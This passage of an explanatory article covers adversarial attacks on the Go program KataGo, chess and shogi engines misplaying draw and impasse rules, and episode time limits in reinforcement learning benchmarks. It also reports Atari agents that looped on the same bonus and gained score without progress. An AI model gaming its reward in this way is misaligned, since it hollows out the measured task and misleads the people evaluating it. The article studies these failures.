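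Starting self-play games from chosen positions can work well for those positions. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that seldom arise otherwise, including a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, which early versions misplayed. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program without access to those positions. It lost to the professional Ryan Li, who played the Flying Dagger, and won a second game in which Li agreed to avoid it. The program had the weakness that the extra positions had removed from KataGo, but two games are weak evidence, and the program also differed from KataGo in design and had far less training.

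After a year of training that included cyclic positions, the December 2023 network no longer lost to the original cyclic adversary, but it lost 91% of its games to the gift adversary. This is only weak evidence that the repair is narrow. A network can't learn about superko from positions about rings of stones, so few people would have expected them to prevent the gift. Stronger evidence comes from new versions of the cyclic attack, which the training mostly did not prevent. A retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

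Tseng and colleagues reported both attacks to Wu, who added positions from them to KataGo's training in February 2024. They then replayed the two adversaries against the network of May 2024:

| Adversary | Victim's visits | Wins against December 2023 network | Wins against May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 512 | 91% | 0% (200 games) |
| Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |

Another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger ring, then won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits. The added training still seems to give some protection beyond the attacks it covers, since the original cyclic adversary had won 97% against a network without that training at the same number of visits. The researchers think the training makes successful attacks harder to find and may narrow their range.

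The gift attack has had no comparable second test. The team trained an adversary against the May network, but it started from a cyclic adversary and found another cyclic attack, so it provides no evidence about new kinds of gift. The old gift adversary's 0 wins in 200 games rule out a win rate above about 2%, but that adversary was highly specialised. It had won no games against one older KataGo network, even at 4 visits, yet Wu found that older networks also misevaluated the positions it produced. A network can therefore have the weakness and still beat this adversary by not entering the positions the adversary can set up. To find out whether the May network evaluates the forbidden recapture correctly, someone would have to train the gift adversary further against it, as the team did with the cyclic one.

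## Chess and shogi: opponents who use the draw rules

In Go, superko prevents endless games by forbidding certain moves. Chess lets players shuffle their pieces back and forth but limits how long they can do it. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. After seventy-five such moves by each side, the game is drawn automatically.

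The rule applies however one-sided the position is. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Alexander Donchenko used it to claim a draw against Hikaru Nakamura, who was one move away from checkmate. The same arrangement of pieces can be a win or a draw, depending on the count. If a player can win an ending only by capturing a piece 45 moves from now, the position is a win with the count at zero but a draw with the count at ten. FIDE, the world chess federation, once allowed extra moves for some of these endings but dropped all the exceptions in 1992.

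The draw rule can save a losing player. Opponents of chess programs have also used it to win games that should have been drawn.

### The counter and the search

An engine tracks the fifty-move rule with a counter of half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). The counter resets to zero after a capture or pawn move and goes up by one after any other move. The game is a draw when the counter reaches 100.

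To choose a move, the engine searches possible continuations and scores the positions where it stops. A score of +1.00 means an advantage worth about one pawn, and 0.00 means an even position or a draw. The evaluation, which scores a position without searching further, may ignore the 50-move counter, but the engine will still find the draw if its search gets that far, as Christopher Whittington notes in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* (2025), a thread on the TalkChess forum. With the counter at 80 or 90, Stockfish, a strong open-source engine, needs only a few milliseconds to search as far as 100 and report 0.00 if the position is drawn.

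Stored scores can make a chess engine misjudge how close a draw is under the fifty-move rule. Engines store the scores of positions they have searched so that they can reuse them when a different order of moves leads to the same position. If the stored entry leaves out the fifty-move counter, the engine may apply a score it found at 10 half-moves to the same position at 95, where a draw is close. If the entry includes the counter, far fewer positions match, so the engine can reuse fewer scores. Stan Arts, in the thread *Hashtable and 50 move rule draws*, describes a compromise that adds the current counter to the depth of the stored search. If the total is below 100, the stored search could not have run into the draw, and the engine can safely reuse its score.

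### Why an engine gives up a pawn

When the pawns are locked together and neither side can break through, the correct score is 0.00, but an engine with slightly more material might rate the position at +0.5. It could push a pawn that the opponent would capture. Losing a pawn normally lowers the score by about 1.0, but this one is stuck and the push would open a line for the engine's pieces, so the engine estimates a drop of only 0.4.

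| Engine's choice | Score with the counter at 20 | Score with the counter at 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Another quiet move | +0.5 | 0.00 (draw) |
| The pawn push | +0.1 | +0.1 |

For most of the fifty moves, the engine scores waiting above the pawn push. Just before the limit, the score for waiting drops to 0.00, so the engine plays the push, although the push's score has not changed.

If e is the engine's score for the blocked position and c is what it thinks the sacrifice costs, it will make the sacrifice at the limit whenever

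e − c > 0.

At +0.5, the engine will give up only a weak pawn. At +1.5, it will give up a sound one, and at +3.5, perhaps a knight.

A player who is really ahead should give back part of the lead to avoid a draw, but an engine that overestimates its position can fall behind by doing this. Suppose it rates a dead-drawn position at +1.5. It can give away material worth 1.4 and still rate its position at +0.1, although it is now 1.4 behind. The opponent can also win the material in stages, because each sacrifice restarts the fifty-move counter and the opponent can wait another fifty moves for the next.

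The engine also gives about the same score to pushing the pawn immediately as to waiting ten moves first. A sacrifice may therefore come very late, and an opponent who knows the rule can predict roughly when.

### Zappa against Rybka, 2007

The engines Zappa and Rybka played a ten-game match in Mexico City in September 2007 for a prize of $10,000. In the fourth game Rybka, playing White, had a queen and five pawns against two rooks, a bishop and one pawn. In *What a way to win*, Doggers reports standing next to the board when Rybka's operator offered a draw at around move 100. Rybka had last moved a pawn at move 60, so the fifty-move-rule counter stood at about 80 half-moves.

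Zappa had a solid defensive position but, according to Doggers, no winning chances. Its operator, Erdogan Günes, still declined the draw offer. He told Doggers during the game that Rybka took the fifty-move rule into account and rated its own position above 0.00, so he expected it to give up a pawn rather than accept the draw.

The full list of moves in Chess Programming Wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* supports this. At move 109, with the counter at 97, Rybka pushed its h-pawn to a square where Zappa could take it. Rybka could have waited only one more move. Zappa took the pawn and checkmated Rybka at move 180.

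Doggers attributes Rybka's positive score to extra material, but the two sides were level at 14 points each by the usual textbook values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, pawn 1). Rybka must have used different piece values or counted something else, perhaps its far-advanced pawns.

The draw rule explains only the first sacrifice. Rybka pushed another pawn at move 120, when the counter was only at 20 and nothing forced it to act. By move 122 it had lost that pawn and one more, and had won one of Zappa's. It had probably overrated its attacking chances, which would also explain why the first sacrifice had looked good enough.

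Zappa won the match 5½ to 4½. If the fourth game had been a draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 5–5. The operator came up with the winning idea and needed to know only one thing about how Rybka chose its moves. The episode disheartened Doggers, a journalist, who lost interest in matches between computers as a result.

### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

A year later, Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka in a game where each side had three minutes for all its moves. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura played a poor opening and let Rybka advance its pawns until the whole board was blocked. He then gave up both rooks, each for a less valuable piece.

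By the standard piece values, each of those trades put Rybka about two points further ahead. But rooks need open lines, and there were none, so the extra material was almost useless. The trades made Rybka's score overstate its position even more, so it could give away more material before it rated a draw as acceptable.

When the fifty-move draw approached, Rybka broke the position open with a pawn move, which Copeland calls a serious error. Rybka was very short of time and missed a chance to set up an unbreakable defence. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of the remaining pawns to bishops as a joke and gave checkmate at move 271. Three minutes for 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move, so time pressure partly explains the loss. In a slower game, Rybka might have drawn even after the pawn move.

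Copeland, who watched many such games live but warns that the memory is a little shaky, recalls that Nakamura and other masters first used blocked positions only to secure draws. Rybka did not learn between games, so the masters could keep experimenting until they found a way to win. The adversaries that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo had the same advantage.

Mackenzie, a chess blogger, mentions similar draws by Nakamura in one-minute games and describes a blocked 2004 game against the engine Fritz 7, running at reduced strength. Mackenzie had blundered and was far behind in material, but Fritz allowed the position to close by move 45. It then shuffled for 49 moves, pushed a pawn at move 94, shuffled for 48 more and pushed another at move 142. It accepted the draw at move 192. Like Rybka, Fritz pushed pawns just before the limit, but this did no harm because the pushes did not open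 the position to attack. Restarting the counter is dangerous only if the available captures and pawn moves make the position worse.

Fritz 9, a later version at full strength, rated a position from the same game at +2.6 after fifteen minutes of analysis. Mackenzie thought any human could see in fifteen seconds that White could not use the extra material. A longer postscript described several ways White might still try to open the position and concluded that they probably failed. Even a person can need some work to tell a blocked position from an almost blocked one.

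### Reducing the score as the counter rises

One repair is to reduce the evaluation gradually as the counter rises, a technique known as damping. The TalkChess thread of 2025 quotes the line that does this in Stockfish. If v is the evaluation and n is the counter, Stockfish uses

v × (1 − n/212).

At n = 90, an advantage of +2.00 shrinks to +1.15. A pawn move or capture returns n to zero and restores the full score of the new position, so the engine now favors making progress before the limit. If we ignore deeper search, it will give up as much as v × n/212 of its score to restart the counter. The table shows this amount for a score of +2.00, next to an older version of the formula in which the score fell steadily to zero at n = 100.

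| Counter | Stockfish's reduced score | Largest loss accepted | Largest loss accepted, older formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | +1.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 80 | +1.25 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| 90 | +1.15 | 0.85 | 1.80 |

Damping makes the engine try its less damaging ways of making progress early, while it still has a choice. But damping does not change the sign of the score, so an engine that wrongly evaluates itself as ahead still does so at n = 90. Once its search finds the draw, it will again make almost any concession to avoid it. One poster, syzygy, first defended the milder formula, arguing that a full reduction to zero would make the engine throw away its whole advantage, but later conceded that the engine will do this anyway when its search finds the draw.

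Stockfish's milder formula came from automated tuning, which adjusts an engine's numbers based on the results of test games. It replaced the older formula, and later rounds of tuning left it more or less unchanged. Whittington objected that it must be wrong near the limit, where it still keeps about half the score even though the position is about to be a draw. He suggested a curve that stays almost flat at first and then falls steeply to zero. Both posters suspected that the tuning had mainly found the best behaviour at low counts. That seems likely, since every game passes through low counts and few get near 100. The tuned formula can therefore be the best one for winning ordinary games and still be a poor defence against an opponent who deliberately runs up the counter.

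Some programmers doubt that an engine should take the fifty-move rule into account. In MahmoudUthman's thread *how do engines that implement 50move Rule avoid this ?*, H. G. Muller argues that the rule "blackmails" engines into bad moves. If an engine that normally makes progress whenever it can has made none in fifty moves, the position is probably a draw, whatever its evaluation, and forcing the engine to reset the counter only helps it lose. An engine that tends to delay pawn pushes in won endings may benefit from being forced to make them. Muller therefore expects the rule to lower some engines' ratings and raise others'. Replying to xr_a_y in *TT and fifty moves rule*, he was more categorical and reported that making an engine account for the rule had only ever weakened it.

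*Hashtable and 50 move rule draws* describes a game, apparently of Chinese chess, in which damping would have helped. An engine with a winning advantage made no progress because its opponent could move a pawn back and forth forever. The engine assigned the pawn almost no value and did not capture it. Damping would have made the engine take the pawn just to restore its score, and the opponent would have lost its waiting moves.

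Another suggestion in MahmoudUthman's thread, from a programmer called Evert, was to keep a separate counter for each side. A side's counter would restart only when that side captured something or pushed a pawn, and the score would drop to zero if the leading side had made no progress for about forty moves. An engine could then no longer restart its own counter by letting the opponent take a piece. But this would not have stopped Rybka in Mexico, because Rybka gave up its pawn by pushing it, which would have counted as progress.

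### Recognising a blocked position

A more direct fix than damping is to teach the engine to recognise positions that nobody can win, since the underlying error is giving them a positive score. Mackenzie proposed a routine that would detect a complete blockade so that an engine with extra material could avoid it, but pointed out that almost-blocked positions would still cause trouble. The programmer would have to decide how blocked a position must be to count, and if the threshold were too low, the engine would give up real winning chances.

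To keep its winning chances, the engine also has to predict the blockade early enough to leave a line open. Once the pawns have locked, a correct score of 0.00 only stops the engine from making its position worse.

After Rybka played a match against the grandmaster Vadim Milov in September 2008, Kaufman (2008) wrote in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* that Rybka 3 handled blocked positions much better than earlier versions, especially with a high "contempt" setting, which makes an engine more reluctant to accept a draw. Kaufman still put avoiding blocked positions first on the list of things to improve. In one game, which Rybka began a pawn down as a handicap, the position closed early and Milov slowly built up an attack while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late. When behind in material, Rybka often closed the position itself to make a draw more likely.

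Contempt can help early in a game by steering the engine away from positions that are likely to lock, but it could hurt near the fifty-move limit. If an engine scores a draw at −0.5 instead of 0.00, a sacrifice that leaves it at −0.3 scores higher than the draw, even though the engine evaluates that position as worse than even.

### Engines trained by self-play

If blocked positions with an extra rook keep ending in draws during self-play, a program like AlphaZero should learn to rate them closer to zero without anyone writing a blockade detector. This works only if self-play produces enough such positions, and two copies of the same strong program gain little by locking the board as Nakamura did.

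AlphaZero's chess network received the no-progress count as an input, so it could learn to give the same arrangement of pieces a lower value at a count of 95 than at 5. A hand-written evaluation that ignores the count can't do that.

A value estimate trained only on results has a different weakness in endings, because it scores a win in ten moves the same as a win in a hundred. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, became known for shuffling its pieces in won endings instead of finishing the game. Suppose one move wins in about 15 moves and has an estimated value of 0.998, while another wins in about 60 and has an estimated value of 0.999. The difference is smaller than the network's usual error, but the engine may still choose the slower move, and may do so again on the next turn.

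The fifty-move rule limits this shuffling. As the counter rises, more shuffling puts the win at risk, so a well-trained network rates it lower and the engine makes a capture or a pawn move. That resets the counter, and the engine can start shuffling again. This usually wastes only time, but it uses up pawn moves, and the engine may eventually have none left that preserve the win.

Leela's developers added a network output called "moves left", which predicts how much longer the game will last. When the engine is winning, its search gives a small bonus to moves that should end the game sooner. In the example, a bonus of 0.0001 for each move saved would add 0.0045 to the faster win, enough to outweigh the difference of 0.001. The bonus has to stay small, because a large one would make the engine choose riskier moves to finish sooner. When the engine is losing, the search instead favors moves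 that should prolong the game.

The moves-left output fixes a gap in the training target, which rewarded winning but not winning quickly. It does not correct a misjudged blockade. If the network evaluates a drawn position as winning, a preference for faster wins could even lead it to try to force a breakthrough.

### Shogi and the entering king

Shogi has no fifty-move rule. Players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so they never run out of material. Most shogi pieces attack mainly forwards, so a king that crosses to the far side of the board gets behind the opponent's pieces and becomes very hard to checkmate. If both kings get there, the game can still reach an impasse, where neither side can win by checkmate.

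The players then count points to decide the result. Each rook or bishop is worth 5 points and every other piece except the king is worth 1, whether on the board or in a player's hand. There are 54 points in all. Under the rule that professionals use, a player with fewer than 24 points loses, and the game is a draw if both have at least 24.

These values have little to do with what the pieces are worth in an ordinary game. A gold general, one of the pieces that usually guard the king, is normally worth several pawns, but in an impasse a gold and a pawn count the same. A player about to lose by 23 points to 31 can therefore get a draw at 24 to 30 by giving up a gold and capturing two pawns. If the opponent is a program with an ordinary evaluation, it would count that trade as a gain in material, although the trade turns its win into a draw.

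Self-play is unlikely to teach the count quickly if impasses are as rare as they are in professional games. *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a Japanese study of how AI has changed the choice of openings in professional shogi, reports 2,379 games with a winner, 60 draws by repetition and 6 draws by impasse in the year to March 2012, or about one impasse in 400 games.

By then, programmers had identified positions with an entered king as a separate problem. *入玉後評価関数の作成* (2012), a University of Tokyo paper, is about building evaluation functions specifically for positions after a king has entered the far side of the board.

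In 2013, five shogi professionals played a match against five programs, the second in a series called Denōsen. According to *現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013), a report on the match in a Japanese computing magazine, the program GPS Shogi ran on about 700 computers for the final game and beat Hiroyuki Miura, one of the highest-ranked professionals. Yasuaki Tsukada, a former holder of a major title, drew with the program Puella α, according to Nishitani (2018), a student thesis on computer shogi. The draw fits the weakness described above, but doesn't by itself establish that the program misjudged a count. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the Rybka game, where the operator predicted the mistake.

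Shogi software often uses a stricter version of the impasse rule, which a program can apply without an agreement between the players. On its turn, a side can declare a win if its king has reached the last three ranks and is not in check, at least ten of its other pieces are there too, and it has enough points. Only pieces in those ranks or in hand count toward its points. The side that moved first needs 28 points and the other side needs 27. The two thresholds add up to 55, one more than the total available, so the sides can never both qualify at once. A program can therefore win a position that professionals would call a draw at 28 to 26.

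A program needs to train under the version of the rule it will meet in play. AlphaZero's shogi network received every piece on the board and in hand as input, which is all the information the count requires. But its value estimates for positions with entered kings depended on how self-play scored those games, and any game that ran past the length cap was recorded as a draw in the training data, whatever the count.

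## Time limits in reinforcement learning benchmarks

Like AlphaZero's training games, episodes in most reinforcement learning benchmarks have a length cap. A simulated robot might get 1,000 steps to run as far as it can before the software puts it back at the start. The learning algorithm has to assume something about what would have happened after the cutoff, and that assumption is often wrong.

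### Two meanings of a time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) distinguishes two reasons for a time limit. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, so the agent must collect as much reward as it can in T steps and nothing after step T matters. In other cases the task has no natural end, and researchers cut episodes short only to help training. For example, a walking robot that often restarts meets a wider range of situations than one that walks for an hour.

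The two meanings call for different training targets. A target is the number towards which training moves the value estimate after each step. Suppose an action earns a reward r and leads to a state s′. The usual target is

y = r + γ v(s′).

Here v(s′) is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from s′. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Using v(s′) in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping.

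| What ends the episode | Target |
|---|---|
| The agent falls, crashes or reaches its goal (termination) | y = r |
| A limit that is part of the task runs out (also a termination) | y = r, and the agent needs to see the time left |
| A limit that exists only for training runs out (truncation) | y = r + γ v(s′) |

A robot that earns 1 point per step and could walk forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If a training time limit stops it, the correct target for its last step is still 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Code that treats the cutoff as a fall sets that target to 1, so the agent learns to greatly undervalue a good step.

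### What an agent learns without a clock

When the limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on the time left. Pardo and colleagues show this with a small puzzle, the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1.

With a limit of ten steps, jumping on the last step earns 1, while jumping on the first earns 1 and then loses 9. An agent with a clock can learn to wait nine steps and jump. Without a clock, state A looks the same every time. If the agent tries the jump equally often at each of the ten steps, its results average −3.5, so it learns never to jump. Pardo and colleagues say that staying put is the best such an agent can do whenever the limit is longer than one step. (There is a small exception at two steps, where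 jumping at random half the time would earn 0.25 on average.)

The paper's second example is a grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and standing still gives 0. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal.

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50 and each move gives a reward of −1, so a cell one step from the goal is worth 49. From a cell two steps away, heading for the goal is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49 ≈ 47.5 if the agent has two or three steps left. With only one step left, the agent can't reach the goal, so it should stand still.

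An agent without a clock has to keep one value for all these situations. In two cases out of three the episode continues after the move, and the target includes the next cell's 49. In the third case the time runs out, and the target is just the −1 for moving. The learned value is the average:

v = 2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) + 1/3 × (−1) ≈ 31.3.

| Steps left | Best choice | True value | Value learned without a clock |
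|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Move towards the goal | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 1 | Stand still | 0 | 31.3 |

The error spreads to other cells through bootstrapping. By the same formula, a cell three steps from the goal gets a value of about 19.7, and a cell four steps away gets about 12. The agent can't cover four steps in a three-step episode, but it sets off anyway and is penalized for moving. More training doesn't remove the error, just as it didn't for AlphaZero's Go network, which had no input showing how close a game was to the cap.

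The agent could act perfectly in this grid without a clock by walking to a goal only when it is at most three steps away and otherwise standing still. If it followed this rule from the start of each episode, it would never run out of time on the way. It still needs the clock to learn the right values, because during training it tries random moves and reaches the same cell with different amounts of time left. Algorithms that learn from the total reward of complete episodes, without bootstrapping, avoid this error, but they still can't solve the Last Moment problem.

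### Adding the time left to the input

Pardo and colleagues added a single number, the remaining time, to the inputs of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared PPO with and without this input on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, and ran each version ten times.

The clock improved performance on many of the tasks and made training more stable. On some, including the two-legged walkers Walker2d and Humanoid, the agent without the clock kept up at first and then levelled off. A clumsy walker falls long before the limit, so it rarely times out. As it improves, it reaches the limit more often, and states that look alike start to produce different total rewards. Better play therefore makes the awkward endings more common in these tasks, whereas it made them rarer in the board games.

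With a discount factor (γ) of 1, where later rewards count in full, the agent without a clock often failed to learn at all. On a pole-balancing task, the agent with a clock correctly learned that the value of a state falls as time runs out, while the agent without one learned a single constant value. If an agent earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, the value of its state is about 100 with 1,000 steps left, 63 with 100 left and less than 10 with 10 left.

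A clock also lets an agent take risks at the right time. In another of the paper's examples, a car sits in a slow queue nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. With plenty of time, the car should wait, since it will almost certainly reach the exit. If it always overtook, it would get there only about 35% of the time. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better. PPO with a clock learned to switch from waiting to overtaking as time ran short. Without a clock, it could only learn a fixed choice for each place in the queue.

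Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a 300-step limit and a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". It would have fallen a moment later, but the episode ended first. Without a clock and with γ = 1, it instead learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

### Learning to continue past the limit

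If the goal is to hop indefinitely, the final lunge is a mistake. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues leave the clock out of the agent's observations and bootstrap at the time limit, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping (see the last row of the table of targets).

With this change, a Hopper trained only on 200-step episodes, each roughly a second and a half of simulated time, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When trained on 300-step episodes, the corrected agent also clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, even when ordinary PPO trained on 1,000-step episodes. In another task, a ball has to push a cube to one target after another. The 50-step training episodes were usually long enough for only one target, but the corrected agent did far better than the ordinary one in 1,000-step tests.

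Each of these policies does worse under the other meaning of the limit. The lunging Hopper would fall as soon as the simulation continued past step 300. The Hopper that can hop for hours would lose a little distance in a 300-step contest, because it would not lunge at the end.

The mismatch can lower the agent's score by much more than that. Suppose the agent in the grid stands next to the goal worth 20 and seven steps from the goal worth 50. With unlimited time, going to the farther goal is worth about 40 after discounting and going to the nearer one is worth 19, so an agent trained for unlimited time heads for the farther goal. Under a three-step limit, it would run out of time and lose 3 points, when it could have gained 19 at the nearer goal.

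An ordinary agent, with no clock and no bootstrapping at the limit, gets both versions of the grid wrong. It walks towards goals it has no time to reach, and it undervalues distant goals because each extra step cuts their value by about a third. At seven steps away, the formula gives the goal worth 50 a value of about 1.

Misread time limits also explain some problems with experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large store of old steps could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on one of that study's grid tasks. When they then bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference. The likely reason is that an untrained agent runs out of time all over the grid, and each timeout is stored as though the task itself had ended in that cell. These records keep lowering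 the agent's value estimates long after it has learned to reach the goal.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) confirmed in *Learning to Locomote* that bootstrapping at the limit also helps with a different algorithm and physics simulator. The gains were clearest for the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the 1,000-step limit more readily than the other robots. They also noted that researchers often overlook bootstrapping at the limit or leave it out of their papers. Two papers can therefore report different results for nominally the same algorithm because they treat step 1,000 differently.

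Bootstrapping at the limit gives an accurate target only if the estimate v(s′) is accurate. If every short episode starts from the same state, the agent may learn little about the states beyond the limit. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) offers an alternative that doesn't rely on an estimate. The paper lets episodes run past their nominal limit so that the states before it get nearly complete totals. If rewards are at most r_max per step, then the part still missing after n extra steps is at most

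r_max × γⁿ / (1 − γ).

With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring the missing part of the discounted return below 1 point, out of a possible 100. This is simple, but it adds a lot of computation relative to the original run if the nominal episodes are short.

### From one signal to two

Much of this confusion came from a single variable in Gym, the OpenAI library that preceded Gymnasium. After each step, Gym returned a value called `done`, which was true whenever the episode had ended for any reason. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was responsible, but many programmers did not know about it. They wrote the target as

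`reward + (1 - done) * gamma * next_value`,

which removes the future value at every ending, including timeouts.

The Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Gymnasium, describes in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* how the maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 (DQN, or deep Q-network, is another common algorithm). Only one, from Google's TensorFlow Agents project, handled the two endings correctly. The foundation's *Gym Release Notes* (2022) state that most deep reinforcement learning implementations were wrong for this reason. Four tutorials are weak evidence for such a broad claim, although the maintainers had presumably seen a lot of other code.

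Version 0.25, released that month, introduced separate `terminated` and `truncated` signals, and version 0.26 made them the default in September. The correct target now differs from the old one by a single word:

`reward + (1 - terminated) * gamma * next_value`.

The maintainers rejected a less disruptive change, such as a special version of `done` that carried the extra information, because old programs would have kept running and ignored it. Returning five values instead of four made old code fail visibly, so developers had to revise it. They could still reintroduce the mistake by combining the two signals into one `done` and using it in the old formula.

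The two signals can also be true at once, for example when a robot falls on the last permitted step. The new formula handles this correctly because it leaves out future rewards whenever the robot falls, even if time runs out on the same step.

Designers still have to decide which signal each ending should send. The release that introduced the two signals also changed which one Gym's car-racing game sends when the car finishes its last lap. Towers and colleagues explain that Gymnasium treats its time limit as a truncation by default. If a task has a real deadline, its designer should report a termination instead and let the agent see the time left. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the same advice, and Gymnasium includes a component that adds the current time step to the agent's input.

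Current libraries mostly follow the distinction. *RL Algorithms*, in the documentation for the popular training library Stable Baselines3, says that the library's algorithms that learn from stored experience handle timeouts properly, with an option to restore the old behaviour. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for such algorithms.

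The program needs the right next state as well as correct signals. Training software often runs episodes back to back, so the entry stored after a timeout is the first state of a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training code for graphics processors, therefore requires the program to supply a separate value for the state where the old episode stopped.

Storing experience complicates timeouts further, as *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes for simulated legged robots. PPO uses its data immediately and then discards it, so it can calculate v(s′) once, when the timeout happens. An algorithm that stores its data may reuse the same timeout much later, when both its policy and its value estimates have changed. The paper's solution is to save the final state rather than its value, and recalculate the value each time.

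People who only evaluate a finished policy can make the same mistake. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes robot trials in which the evaluator assumes that no timed-out attempt would ever have succeeded. This makes a slow but competent robot look worse than it is. Developers face a similar judgment when a length limit cuts off a language model's answer during training.

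### Atari scores and the length of an episode

Atari games became a standard test for reinforcement learning after *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced software that lets a program play them from the screen image. The software can end an episode after a chosen number of frames. At 60 frames a second, a five-minute cap is 18,000 frames and a thirty-minute cap is 108,000.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that papers used different time caps, so their scores were not comparable. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to playing time, so a thirty-minute cap gives it about six times the score of a five-minute cap. Several leading agents also had nearly identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball, because they all played until the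 cap and scored about as much as possible in that time. The highest published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, was almost certainly an error, since it seemed impossible to reach in thirty minutes.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained two agents and recorded their scores after different playing times. The agents were Rainbow, then a leading Atari agent, and Rainbow-IQN, the researchers' improved version of it. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the human world record.

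| | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median game | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow-IQN, median game | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow, mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow-IQN, mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Rainbow's median score with a thirty-minute cap is the same as Rainbow-IQN's with a five-minute cap. If one paper had tested Rainbow with the longer cap and another had tested Rainbow-IQN with the shorter one, comparing their medians would have shown no improvement.

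Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the time cap, partly because human players set their records over several hours. But without a cap, some agents never stop playing, and the researchers counted such games as 200% of the human record. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN can play indefinitely, while Rainbow scores less than 1% of the record. This game accounts for more than half of the difference between the two agents' mean scores without a cap.

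They also had to deal with faults in the emulator. BattleZone regularly froze, and even 20 hours of random actions would then neither earn a reward nor end the game. A single freeze could ruin a whole training run, so they ended any episode in which the agent had gone five minutes without a reward, and set a practical maximum of 100 hours.

This rule doesn't catch an agent that keeps earning small rewards in a loop. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the agent changes level, and it learned to collect the same one repeatedly until time ran out. Agents fell into similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. With a time cap, a looping agent can end with an ordinary-looking score that doesn't show whether it was still making progress when time ran out. The choice of human baseline can also hide the problem. The usual human score for Bank Heist is 753, while the world record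 is 82,058, so a looping agent could look superhuman compared with the usual score but still be far below the record.

Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, argues for keeping a thirty-minute cap because agents in games such as Kangaroo would otherwise circle forever. Fan also thinks that an agent should have to reach a high score quickly. That is reasonable to test, but it makes the limit part of the task, and these agents normally see only the game screen, not the time remaining. In practice, this probably does little harm. An agent that acts every four frames makes 15 decisions a second, so at γ = 0.99 a reward half a minute away counts for only about 1% of its value. The cap can therefore distort the agent's estimates only near the very end of a long game.

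Another old practice was to end a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, even though the game continued. This taught agents to avoid dying, but it also gave them information specific to the game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game is over. Toromanoff and colleagues agree, as does Fan.

The proposal to drop the cap has not become standard. Fan reports that most advanced work used a cap of thirty minutes. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five libraries' versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three versions beat the human baseline in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. The gap came mainly from differences in the libraries' code. One difference was the maximum episode length, and the training curves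 it had affected matched once every library used 108,000 frames, which is also thirty minutes of play.

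## Agents that learn to end an episode early or never finish it

The Atari agents that collected the same bonus in a loop had little reason to move on, because the loop kept earning them points. A different reward can make an agent end every episode as quickly as it can. The outcome depends largely on whether an ordinary step adds or subtracts points.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

No reward follows a termination, so reinforcement learning normally gives the final state a value of zero. Whether zero is attractive depends on the alternative. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, playing on forever is worth 100 times the reward for a single step, whether that reward is positive or negative:

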